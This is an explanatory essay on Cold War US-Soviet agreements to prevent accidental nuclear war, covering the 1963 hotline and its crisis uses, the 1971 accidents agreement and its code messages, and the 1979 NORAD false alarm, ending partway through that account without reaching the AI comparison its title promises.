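# Cold War agreements to prevent accidental war during the arms race, and what they suggest for AI

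## Accidental war and the problem it posed for rivals

Between 1963 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed four agreements intended to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a nuclear war. The first set up the hotline, a direct text link between the two leaderships. The second required each government to report certain nuclear accidents, and the third set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. The fourth created two permanently staffed offices that exchange notices of missile launches and other military activity. None of the agreements removed any weapons, and both countries continued to build thousands of nuclear warheads during those years.

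Each government was therefore preparing to destroy the other while also working with it to prevent an accidental war. Around 1960, a small group of American strategists had argued that the two were consistent, because the danger of the weapons was the reason to cooperate. They began with how a war might start without either side wanting it.

### Four routes to inadvertent war

An inadvertent war is one that neither government set out to start. It arises from accident, misreading, loss of control or escalation in a crisis.

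One risk was a technical accident. A bomber could crash in its own country and a nuclear bomb on board could explode, destroying an air base. Without knowing the cause, the country's leaders might mistake the explosion for the start of an attack.

Unauthorized use is different because somebody intends to fire. In Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, an American general who believes that war is inevitable tries to force his country into striking first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) judged the novel more thoughtful than any nonfiction then available on how a war might start.

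A misread warning could start a war even if no weapon had exploded and everyone had followed orders. Radar operators might mistake a meteor shower for a wave of missiles, leaving their president perhaps fifteen minutes to decide whether to launch before the expected impact.

Escalation is slower. For example, two small states, each backed by a superpower, might go to war. One superpower sends ships to protect its ally, the other sends ships to watch them, and a nervous captain opens fire. Each government responds to the other's last move, and each response seems reasonable to the people who choose it.

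Wan (2019), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), instead grouped false alarms and technical malfunctions together as "accidental use". Separating them is useful because a government would need to tell its rival about an explosion on its own soil, but ask its rival about a strange radar picture. Wan also objected to any simple split between intentional and inadvertent use, since a leader who launches on a false alarm acts deliberately but on a mistaken belief.

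### How an accident becomes a decision

Schelling had built his 1960 article around the same point. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A meteor shower could lead to war only if a frightened government decided to attack in response, and that decision would depend on what the government expected to happen if it waited.

As an invented example, suppose a government expects to lose 80 (in lives, cities or whatever it counts) if it strikes first, 100 if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if peace holds. Let *p* be the government's estimate of the probability that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first means losing 80 for certain, while waiting means an average loss of 100 × *p*. The government does better to wait as long as *p* is below 80 percent, and few radar pictures are convincing enough to push it that high.

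If the same government had missiles accurate enough to destroy much of the enemy's force on the ground, striking first would cut its own loss to 30, and the threshold would drop to 30 percent. An ambiguous warning that it could once have waited out would then be a reason to fire.

The enemy can make the same calculation, which increases the danger. Each side knows that the other is tempted to strike first, so it raises its own estimate of *p* and becomes more tempted itself, and the cycle repeats. Schelling thought that accidental war was possible only because of this urge to strike quickly. A country that loses nothing by striking an hour later can use the hour to find out what happened.

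One way to make waiting safer is to use weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as submarines and missiles in hardened silos, which reduce both the gain from striking first and the loss from waiting. Another is to lower *p* at the critical moment by giving the frightened government better information. Schelling suggested that telling the enemy an accident had occurred, and asking him to hold still until the situation was clearer, might calm him more than leaving him to guess. He also saw that a scare could be hard to end. Two forces on high alert deter each other, but whichever stands down first is exposed, so the governments need a quick way to agree to stand down together.

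The calculation assumes that a government loses nothing by staying at peace, as the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991). A government that expects to lose ground steadily in peacetime has less reason to wait. If it puts the loss from continued peace at 50, the first threshold above falls from 80 percent to 60. A message explaining a radar fault does not address this incentive to attack.

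### Preventing accidents and limiting weapons

An accident-prevention agreement aims to prevent inadvertent war by addressing communication, notification or conduct, and it sets no limit on weapons. An arms limitation agreement caps or cuts the number or type of weapons.

Schelling argued that cutting arsenals could lower or raise the risk of inadvertent war, depending on which weapons were cut. Fewer bombs means fewer to drop by mistake, but a government with a small, exposed force has more reason to fire early, and its nervousness makes its rival nervous. Reliable communications and safe handling also cost money, so a country that slashes its military budget may end up with fewer weapons under poorer control.

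Baklitskiy and Opatowski (2024) write that crisis channels and notifications are comparatively easy to adopt because governments can use them without agreeing on military capabilities or restoring trust. They add that recent years have shown how hard it is to keep such measures separate from wider disputes. Their UNIDIR report, *Nuclear Risks*, covers a 2023 meeting in Switzerland where experts from the five recognized nuclear powers compared their views of nuclear danger.

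Confidence-building measures overlap with accident prevention. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or a rule of conduct that makes a rival's military activity easier to interpret. For example, advance notice of a missile test lets the rival's radar crews know what they are looking at. Most of what the four agreements required fits this description. However, some steps that help prevent accidents, such as a promise to put better locks on one's own warheads, give the rival very little information. Confidence-building measures can also serve purposes that have little to do with accidents. European states invite foreign observers to large army exercises partly to show that no invasion is under way.

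*AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used a broader definition. It counted steps one state takes alone as well as agreements, and it included building trust among their aims.

"Arms control" is an even looser term, and many writers use it for everything above. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) called the hotline the superpowers' first bilateral arms control agreement, although it did not limit any weapons.

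### A shared interest between enemies

That broad usage owes a good deal to *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling and Morton Halperin published in 1961. In the summer of 1960, a group of scholars had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to rethink how to contain the nuclear competition. According to the arms control specialist Michael Krepon in *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Halperin, then a young student of nuclear strategy, wanted a primer that would pull the discussion together and badgered Schelling into writing it with him.

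Schelling and Halperin's central claim was that a country's military relation with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". In the same passage, they wrote that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Krepon reproduced the passage in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) and called it the most widely used definition of the field.

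The superpowers' common interests were less obvious in 1961 than they look now. Jervis recalled that memories of McCarthyism were still fresh, and that talk of common interests with Moscow could sound soft on communism. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the two sides might find something to negotiate about. Schelling and Halperin went further and argued that they had common interests in military policy, where most people assumed that conflict was sharpest. It followed that generals and arms control negotiators should want much the same things. For example, a bomber force that could wait out a false alarm was good for both the United States and the Soviet Union.

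The argument also did not require either side to trust the other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) wrote that open distrust might even help, since governments that pretend to trust each other have trouble saying exactly what they fear. He cited ancient despots who hated one another and kept the peace by exchanging hostages and drinking from the same glass.

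Sceptics have doubted that the danger was ever very large. Jervis found it hard to name a war in which both sides, just after it began, would have preferred to return to the peace. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, took up the historian Geoffrey Blainey's view that no wars are accidental. They warned that some efforts to avoid provoking China over Taiwan could make China's leader more optimistic about fighting. But Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of cases in which governments or officers nearly used nuclear weapons, put the probability of inadvertent use higher than was widely believed.

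The two camps are counting different things. Jervis and Blainey looked at wars that happened, most of them begun when armies needed days or weeks to move and leaders had time to think again. The Chatham House cases are near misses, and nobody knows how often a near miss leads to war. The historical record suggests that inadvertent war is not common, but it is much weaker evidence about decisions made in fifteen minutes. The case for the agreements therefore rests mostly on how much both sides stood to lose, and only a little on estimates of how often such wars occur.

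A subtler objection is that the danger was useful. Leaders behaved cautiously in a crisis partly because they feared losing control of it, and Jervis expected them to push harder if crises came to seem safe. Schelling and Halperin had similarly conceded that an agreement making local wars less likely to spread might make them more likely to start, though they thought this tradeoff could be reasonable. By this reasoning, both superpowers had an interest in limiting the risk but not in eliminating it.

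### Who gains more

Rivals can share an interest and still fail to reach a deal. Realism, the school that dominated American study of international politics after 1945, starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another. Many realists conclude that a state must watch its relative gains, meaning its gains from a deal compared with its rival's. Suppose a treaty saves one country $5 billion a year and its rival $15 billion. Both are richer, but if the rival spends the extra $10 billion on missiles, the first country may be less safe than before. On this view, states turn down deals that help a rival more, even when both would be better off.

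Schelling worried that a narrow measure, examined closely enough to see whom it favoured, might turn out "intolerably biased" towards one side. He thought the biases would tend to cancel out if a package included enough measures. If he was right, small separate agreements should have been harder to reach than large packages.

The opposing view is that the danger of a shared catastrophe outweighs the worry about a rival gaining more. Avoiding nuclear war leaves a government far better off even if its rival benefits slightly more, and the rival cannot easily turn mere survival into an advantage.

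The four agreements bear on both claims. Bitter rivals signed them, one small measure at a time, as we would expect if they feared a common disaster more than they worried that the other side would gain more. But the agreements covered messages and conduct, not weapons, and a realist would expect cooperation to stop there. The agreements may also have benefited both sides so evenly that neither had to choose between avoiding disaster and denying its rival an advantage. The terms of each agreement, and what each government refused to include, help to distinguish these explanations.

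| Agreement | Signed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | June 20, 1963 | Let the two leaderships exchange messages directly and quickly in an emergency |
| Accidents Measures Agreement | September 30, 1971 | Maintain safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use; give immediate notice of nuclear accidents and ambiguous warnings |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) | May 25, 1972 | Prevent collisions, mock attacks and other dangerous encounters between the two navies and their aircraft |
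| Agreement on nuclear risk reduction centers (NRRCs) | September 15, 1987 | Open a staffed office in each capital to exchange notifications |

All four were still in force in January 2020, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. The inventory also lists related agreements, including a 1973 pledge to consult urgently whenever relations carried a risk of nuclear conflict. That pledge stated an intention, whereas the four in the table gave officials and officers specific equipment to use or procedures to follow.

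## The 1963 hotline and its use in crises

### From surprise attack to a telegraph line

The hotline, meant to help prevent accidental war, came out of talks about surprise attack. In 1954 the Soviet Union became the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, and Soviet diplomats also raised the risk of accidental war. At the West's urging, a Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack met in Geneva in 1958. It ended without agreement, and its main result was more technical research, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a negotiating history from the Federation of American Scientists. Miller attributed the failures of these years to the two governments worrying about different risks and wanting different things from the talks.

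Also in 1958, Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to American officials that the American and Soviet leaders should have a direct link. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) recounts that in 1960 Gorkin put the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and to John F. Kennedy, then running for president. Both were interested. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at the Vienna summit of June 1961, but nobody raised it there.

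By the summer of 1962 both governments had proposed the idea, but only in draft treaties on "general and complete disarmament", under which countries would give up nearly all their armed forces. The American draft of April 18 called for fast, reliable communications among heads of government and with the UN secretary-general. Soviet diplomats added a similar clause to their draft on July 16, but refused to adopt it separately from the rest of their disarmament program.

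In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For the next 13 days Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained mostly through ordinary diplomatic channels, which were far too slow. American officials needed more than 12 hours to receive and translate one 3,000-word message from Khrushchev (Maranzani, 2013, *In Case of Emergency*). At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. On October 27 Khrushchev gave up on the diplomatic route and broadcast his reply over Radio Moscow, which reached Kennedy quickly but also made the message public.

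Khrushchev had earlier assured Kennedy that he would not put missiles in Cuba, so Kennedy had reason to doubt even the messages that arrived on time. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that this deception had undermined trust in every existing channel between the two men. On its face, a faster telegraph could not do much to restore that trust.

On December 12, 1962, American diplomats gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a working paper on reducing the risk of war through "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". It contained several measures, including a direct link between capitals, and this time the Americans said governments could adopt them together or one at a time. They suggested keeping the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, but saw no need to list the occasions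 in advance.

The Soviet government accepted the hotline proposal on April 5, 1963. This surprised officials in Washington, who attributed the change to the Cuban missile crisis. The two delegations signed a memorandum of understanding on June 20, and it took effect the same day. Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it a "limited but practical step forward" and hoped for broader measures.

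The hotline proposal stalled while it was part of a larger package, but the two governments agreed on it about six months after the Americans offered it separately. Schelling's reasoning about bias suggests the opposite, that a large package should have been easier to agree on than a single measure. However, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments by then, so the separate offer does not fully explain the agreement.

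### What the two governments agreed to

The memorandum, only a few sentences long, requires each government to run its own end of the link, keep it working continuously and promptly deliver any message to its own head of government. It does not require either leader to send messages, answer them or tell the truth in them.

Nearly all the agreement's detail is in a technical annex, which Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* reprints in full. The main circuit was a telegraph cable that ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow and could carry messages in both directions at once. A second circuit, by radio through Tangier in Morocco, let the operators coordinate their work and was to carry the leaders' messages if the cable failed.

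Moscow sent its messages in Russian and Washington sent its messages in English, so each government received the other leader's exact words and had its own linguists translate them. To make this possible, the Soviet Union gave the United States four sets of Russian teleprinters and received four English sets, without payment on either side. Both countries included a year's supply of spare parts.

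To encrypt the hotline's messages, the United States sold the Soviet Union four encoding machines at cost. The machines used keying tapes, which held the settings for scrambling and unscrambling messages. Each government prepared the tapes for the messages it sent. Soviet officials gave theirs to the American embassy in Moscow, which passed them on to the terminal in Washington, and American officials did the same through the Soviet embassy.

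The two governments divided the costs just as carefully. The Soviet Union paid to lease the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for Washington to London, and they split the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki. Few if any clauses in the annex favour either side. A government that watched its relative gains closely could sign this agreement as easily as one that cared only about avoiding war, so we cannot tell from the hotline alone which kind of government signed it.

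The first American hotline terminal was a set of teleprinters in the Pentagon, not a red telephone on the president's desk. *Hotline Agreements*, a reference page from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, explains that the two countries decided against voice because it would have made the leaders depend on rapid interpretation. An interpreter's mistake, a badly chosen phrase or a burst of temper could have made a crisis worse, and a printed message gave the receiving side time to read it carefully before responding. American operators opened the line on August 30, 1963, with the typist's sentence about a quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet, followed by the numerals. Operators then tested the line every day.

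The two governments have replaced the equipment several times:

- In September 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet. These began working in January 1978, when the radio circuit closed and the cable became the backup. On the day they signed, they also concluded a separate agreement on which nuclear accidents and warnings to report to each other.
- In July 1984 they agreed to add facsimile machines, which could send maps and drawings as well as text. The machines were working by 1986.
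- In 2007 they set up a dedicated computer network, and email over it began on January 1, 2008.

Even after the improvements, it remained unclear whether the line would survive an attack. Strategists had wanted it to help limit or stop a war as well as prevent one, and Schelling thought that ending an unintended nuclear war would be the hardest problem any modern country had faced. But a Harvard group warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive more than a very limited nuclear exchange. The defence scholar Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991.

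### Six days in June 1967

Sources disagree about when the leaders first used the line. The Arms Control Association's page dates the first American use to November 22, 1963, the day of Kennedy's assassination. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, from the official collection of US diplomatic documents, identifies a Soviet message of June 5, 1967, as the first substantive one since the line opened. The later date is better supported because the State Department's historians worked from the messages themselves, while the Arms Control Association cites no text from 1963 and acknowledges that neither government has released an official list of uses. Operators may still have exchanged a routine message in 1963, since the note calls the 1967 message only the first "substantive" one.

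The June 1967 messages are also the only complete set that scholars can easily consult. They date from the Six-Day War, in which Israel, backed by the United States, fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan, backed by the Soviet Union. The crisis began on May 12, when Soviet leaders passed Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt expelled UN peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula and then, on May 23, closed the Straits of Tiran, which Israel considered an act of war.

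Nobody used the hotline during these three weeks. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged letters through ordinary channels on May 27 and 28, and Kosygin left Johnson's unanswered. Simon and Simon count the failure to use the hotline as evidence against Moscow, since it fits a government that was in no hurry to calm things down. But Johnson did not use the hotline either, even though he was asking for joint action to prevent a war.

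Israel attacked on June 5. Kosygin's message arrived just before 8 a.m. Washington time. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled that before it came, Soviet operators had asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. While the Americans waited for Johnson, they used the line to resend a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. They understood the line to be for leaders only, so they labelled the telegram as preliminary to the president's arrival.

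Over the six days, Kosygin sent nine messages and Johnson sent ten. Rusk's telegram brings the official count to 20. Kosygin began every exchange except one. The messages were short, averaging 99 words in Russian from Moscow and 167 in English from Washington.

Kosygin's first message was vague. He called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel, but he proposed no steps of his own. The message would have been just as useful a few hours later by ordinary telegram. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted it before the war began, partly because it mentions only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. They acknowledge that the officials may instead have been behind on the news.

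On June 6, the hotline let the two leaders reach each other faster than Moscow could reach its own diplomats, a problem the designers had not solved. The Soviet leadership settled on a negotiating position overnight, but Kosygin's message did not go out for about ten hours. By the time Johnson's reply reached Moscow, the American and Soviet ambassadors to the United Nations were already negotiating a ceasefire in New York, and the Soviet ambassador was short of instructions. A Soviet deputy foreign minister had to telephone him on an open line, ignoring the usual security rules, to say new orders were coming. That evening, Kosygin used the hotline to tell Johnson about the resulting ceasefire resolution, which Johnson already knew about.

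The hotline had a small success the same day. Soviet media had accused the United States of taking part in the Israeli attack, and American diplomats had complained without much effect. Johnson repeated the complaint over the hotline and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Soviet officials asked the crews of their ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting. The crews said no, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. Kosygin did not tell Johnson this, so American diplomats spent several more days rebutting an accusation that Moscow had already dropped.

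The hotline exchange closest to what its designers intended came on June 8, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean. Naval telegrams in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that the American Sixth Fleet ordered two carriers to launch eight armed attack aircraft with fighter cover to defend the ship. A Soviet commander watching the aircraft could easily have concluded that the United States was entering the war.

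Johnson started this exchange, telling Kosygin what had happened and explaining that the forces he was sending were only there to investigate. It was the first Kosygin had heard of the attack. He passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson thought Johnson's gesture had made a strong impression on the Russians. In the *Liberty* exchange, the United States was using the hotline to explain its fleet movements. Official American histories have tended to present the whole week that way, but most of the other messages were about the ceasefire.

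On June 10 Israel was advancing into Syria despite the ceasefire, and Soviet leaders feared it would take Damascus. Two hours after breaking off relations with Israel, the Soviet government used the line to warn Johnson of a "grave catastrophe". Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own and take the necessary steps, "including military". He ended by asking for Johnson's views.

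The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* reports that Soviet operators sent the message at 8:48 a.m. Washington time, the Pentagon had it at 8:52, a translator had read it out by 9:00, and it reached Johnson at 9:05. This took seventeen minutes, compared with 12 hours in 1962, but that was still longer than the fifteen minutes or so that Schelling thought a president would have to decide what to do about a radar warning. The line could help in a crisis that built up over hours or days, but leaders would have struggled to use it to clear up a false alarm before the missiles were due to land.

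Johnson's advisers met in the White House Situation Room. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, CIA director Richard Helms later said that for the first couple of hours people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at such a meeting. Johnson's replies contained no threats. He told Kosygin that Israel had accepted the ceasefire and did not intend to occupy Damascus. Kosygin answered that this was "not borne out" by events and asked him to press Israel harder. Johnson asked Kosygin to contact the Syrians, because the United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, and Kosygin did. The two men exchanged six messages in just over three hours, by which time the fighting was dying down.

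According to his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, whose 1986 book on nuclear policy Miller quotes, Johnson thought the threat called for toughness and also ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Some historians credit this move with making Moscow back down. But Simon and Simon cite research by the historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, who found that the fleet's operational orders went out too late to make a difference. The main remaining explanations for Moscow's retreat are Johnson's messages and the Israeli halt, and the record does not show which mattered more. Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway.

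A smaller episode shows how speed can leave leaders without information they want. That morning, Moscow told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer in Washington, to find out informally how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened. By the time Sedov asked an American official, Raymond Garthoff, over lunch, the crisis had passed. If the exchange between the leaders had gone badly that morning, Kosygin would have had to decide without the answer.

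Two weeks later, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Johnson praised Kosygin for starting the exchanges and suggested that they meet every year. Kosygin declined, saying that Johnson could always reach him on the hotline.

### Pressure and protest after 1967

Neither leader used the line again for about four years, even when North Korea seized an American naval ship, the USS *Pueblo*, in January 1968. Johnson instead wrote to Kosygin for help through the US embassy in Moscow, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1968) shows.

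The next known use came during the war between India and Pakistan in December 1971, in which the Soviet Union supported India and the United States leaned towards Pakistan. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, recalled in his memoirs that he and an aide drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure". In it, Nixon urged quick action to avoid "consequences neither of us want". Kissinger wanted the Soviet government to press India, and he thought it would take the demand more seriously if it came over the hotline. The message was not prompted by an accident or misreading.

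In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, exchanged 30 messages that month. Only eight went over the hotline, because ordinary diplomatic channels had become faster. Brezhnev first used it on October 23, after Israel ignored a ceasefire he had negotiated with Kissinger in Moscow. Nixon quickly replied that he would not let their settlement collapse, and the two exchanged five messages that day.

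The most dangerous messages of the crisis were not sent over the hotline. On October 24 Brezhnev warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to the Middle East on its own, and the United States responded by raising its forces to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert. Nixon did not use the hotline to explain the alert. Brezhnev used it again late on October 26 to tell Nixon that the alert had surprised him and to ask him to keep his promises. Nixon replied twice within hours. In his second message, he said that Israel had let a supply convoy through to an Egyptian army it had surrounded.

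Jimmy Carter used the hotline more freely than any president before him. In *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, Simon and Simon (2024) found ten messages between him and Brezhnev, and perhaps two more whose texts are unavailable. Carter began all six of their exchanges.

| Carter's first message | Subject | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 4, 1977 | Talks on limiting nuclear weapons | Replied through ordinary channels |
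| October 5, 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Offered to cooperate |
| February 17, 1979 | China's attack on Vietnam | Told Carter to take it up with China |
| September 25, 1979 | A Soviet brigade in Cuba | Refused to withdraw it |
| December 29, 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Rejected the protest the same day |
| December 3, 1980 | Unrest in Poland | Did not reply |

None of these was the kind of superpower crisis that the designers had in mind. Carter's staff had briefed him on the line's purpose, but he used it for arms talks anyway. The message alarmed Soviet officials, who took anything on the hotline very seriously, and they indirectly asked him not to do it again. In 1980 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, cited earlier departures from the line's purpose to argue for another, and Carter sent Brezhnev a short notice that an American statement on Poland was coming.

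Carter's message on Afghanistan was the sharpest he sent as president. He called the invasion a "clear threat to peace", demanded a prompt withdrawal and warned that relations would suffer around the world. Brezhnev answered that the matter concerned only the Soviet Union and Afghanistan, and asked whether Carter had consulted him before massing American warships near Iran. Carter then called the reply false on television, so the exchange was no longer private. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for nine years.

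### Temporary trust or a neutral conduit

By the early 1970s, speed was no longer a good reason to use the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. In their 2020 article, Simon and Simon attribute this to what the hotline had come to symbolize. A leader who writes on it acts as if he trusts the other to want peace, which invites the other to act the same way. Sociologists call this "altercasting", which means taking on a role that pushes the other person into the matching one. The trust is thin and lasts no longer than the crisis. It also requires that both leaders see the situation as a crisis, keep the exchange private and between themselves, and lack the kind of personal trust that would make the hotline unnecessary.

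The best evidence for this is Johnson's complaint about the Soviet press. American diplomats had made the same complaint through lower-level channels with little effect, but Kosygin acted on it when it came over the hotline. He later told the Egyptian ambassador that Johnson had given his personal word that American forces were not involved. The paper also cites the 1973 war as an example of this pattern. Nixon and Brezhnev had built a good personal relationship and relied on ordinary letters for the first two weeks of the war. Brezhnev switched to the hotline when that relationship came under strain.

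However, Kosygin did not have to rely on Johnson's word. Soviet intelligence had seen no unusual American activity, and Soviet ships confirmed that American planes had stayed out of the fighting. A message can be useful because it prompts a rival to check, even if he does not believe it. Nixon is also an awkward example, since Watergate distracted him for much of the war and Kissinger did much of the work.

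The threat of June 10 is harder to reconcile with the theory. Simon and Simon argue that trust had weakened by then because Israel kept fighting after Johnson had promised to restrain it. That is plausible, but if friendly messages are evidence of trust and hostile ones are evidence that trust has ended, it is hard to say what would count against the theory. The messages are also open to interpretation. In 2017 Simon and Simon read Kosygin's first message as a calculated step, perhaps meant to buy time for the Arab armies, but in 2020 they read it as the start of his turn towards trust.

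They acknowledge other limits. Soviet documents are scarce, both of their cases ended peacefully, and they accept that deterrence and the superpowers' control over their allies also helped end the two wars.

Miller's account needs fewer assumptions. He describes the hotline as a conduit that can calm or inflame a crisis, depending on what leaders send over it. This description fits the Soviet threat in 1967, Kissinger's pressure in 1971 and Carter's protest in 1979, as well as Johnson's explanation about the *Liberty*. Miller adds that a dishonest leader could use the line to deceive.

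Kissinger chose the hotline in 1971 even though he could have sent the same words another way, most likely because both governments treated a hotline message as personal and urgent. Jervis had suggested in 1970 that using the line adds emphasis, which explains more of the record than trust does. The emphasis made Johnson's reassurance more convincing and Kosygin's threat more frightening. It can also wear off, which may partly explain why Carter's use of the line for arms talks shocked Moscow in 1977 and why Brezhnev could ignore his message on Poland in 1980. Carter had also just lost an election, so ignoring him carried little risk for Brezhnev.

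Both readings deal with messages that someone chose to send. But the two leaders did not use the hotline in May 1967, during three weeks in which war was approaching, and the United States did not use it in October 1973 to explain why it had put its forces on alert. These silences did not violate the 1963 agreement.

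## The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and false warnings

The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Washington on September 30, 1971, required each government to report certain accidents and warnings to the other.

### A by-product of the arms talks

American and Soviet diplomats opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 to negotiate limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them. In early sessions they also discussed accidental war, and found enough shared concern for an agreement to look possible. According to the U.S. Department of State's negotiating history, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, the two delegations then set up two working groups. One worked out what the governments should tell each other after a nuclear incident, and the other looked for ways to improve the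 hotline. By the summer of 1971 the delegations had resolved the main issues and sent drafts home for approval.

The two governments signed the accident agreement eight months before the first SALT limits on weapons, which came in May 1972. Either delegation could have held the accident measures back until the weapons limits were ready, as Soviet diplomats had done with the hotline in 1962, but neither did. Signing early committed each government to little, because the wording left most of the important judgments to whichever one had the accident.

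### What each government promised

The first six articles contain the working duties. They differ a good deal in how much the other side could see.

| Article | Duty | Could the rival check? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintain and improve safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use | No |
| 2 | Give immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and try to make the weapon harmless | Only if the weapon exploded or the accident happened in view |
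| 3 | Give immediate notice of unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or of signs of interference with them | Hardly ever |
| 4 | Give advance notice of planned missile launches that go beyond national territory towards the other side | Yes |
| 5 | In other unexplained nuclear incidents, act so as to avoid being misread | In part |
| 6 | Use mainly the hotline for urgent messages | Yes |

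Under Article 1, each government agreed to improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary". A government that thought its safeguards were good enough could leave them unchanged and still comply.

Articles 2 and 3 require a government to report an event only if it could create a risk of nuclear war, and that government decides whether it could. A nuclear explosion would be hard to hide, but foreign satellites might not detect a fire beside a warhead on a closed base. Article 2 also requires the owner to disarm or destroy the weapon. American missiles on alert carried no device for destroying them after launch, so the United States had little means of doing this once a missile was in flight.

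Article 3 covers the situation closest to Schelling's meteor shower example. A government that sees something odd on its radar tells its rival, which can reply that it has launched nothing. But the evidence is on the first government's own screens, so if its officers decide after a few minutes that the screens were wrong, outsiders may never learn of the warning.

Compliance with Article 4 is much easier to verify. The other side's radars and satellites would detect the launch, and that side would know whether it had received notice beforehand. The tradeoff was a narrow scope. A Soviet test missile that came down inside the Soviet Union needed no notice, and neither did an American one fired from California into the central Pacific. The two governments closed these gaps only in 1988, with a separate agreement on launches.

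Under Article 5, a government "may" inform the other or ask it for information when it sees fit. The remaining articles provide for consultations "as mutually agreed", give the agreement unlimited duration and bring it into force on signature. The agreement provides for no inspections and sets no penalty for staying silent.

### Six code messages

Ordinary hotline messages took time to compose, send and translate. On September 30, 1976, American and Soviet officials signed a protocol in Geneva that replaced the first few sentences with a code. Drennon (1977), in *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a Pentagon paper for the White House, attached a copy. Each message consisted of the word ATOM and a number, and each government kept the matching full text on file:

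- 111 reported an incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.
- 222 reported unidentified objects on missile warning systems and asked for urgent clarification.
- 333 did the same for interference with those systems.
- 444 reported that a failed launch had sent an unarmed missile the wrong way.
- 555 asked the other side to explain a nuclear incident.
- 666 explained a nuclear incident so that the other side would not misread the sender's actions.

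A government that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. For the other three codes, it could send what it thought necessary. The protocol took effect in March 1977.

Drennon estimated that a message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Approval was the slow part, because the duty officer in the Pentagon could not release anything until the White House confirmed that the president had agreed to it. So nobody could send the 222 message without first reaching the president, who might be asleep, even when a missile was supposedly minutes away.

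The public did not learn of the protocol for decades. *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a Washington group that collects declassified records, suggests that it stayed entirely secret until the Carter library released it in 2013. Anyone who judged the 1971 agreement before then did so without seeing the instructions to officials for carrying it out.

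### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At about three in the morning on November 9, 1979, Colonel William Odom telephoned his chief, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. In a second call he raised the figure to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recounted the story in his memoirs as Brzezinski had told it to him, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) sets it beside the official documents. The numbers are uncertain, as a later release from the Archive puts the count on the warning screens at 1,400.

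The missiles came from software that simulated a Soviet attack, which had somehow passed from a test computer to the live display at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure exactly.

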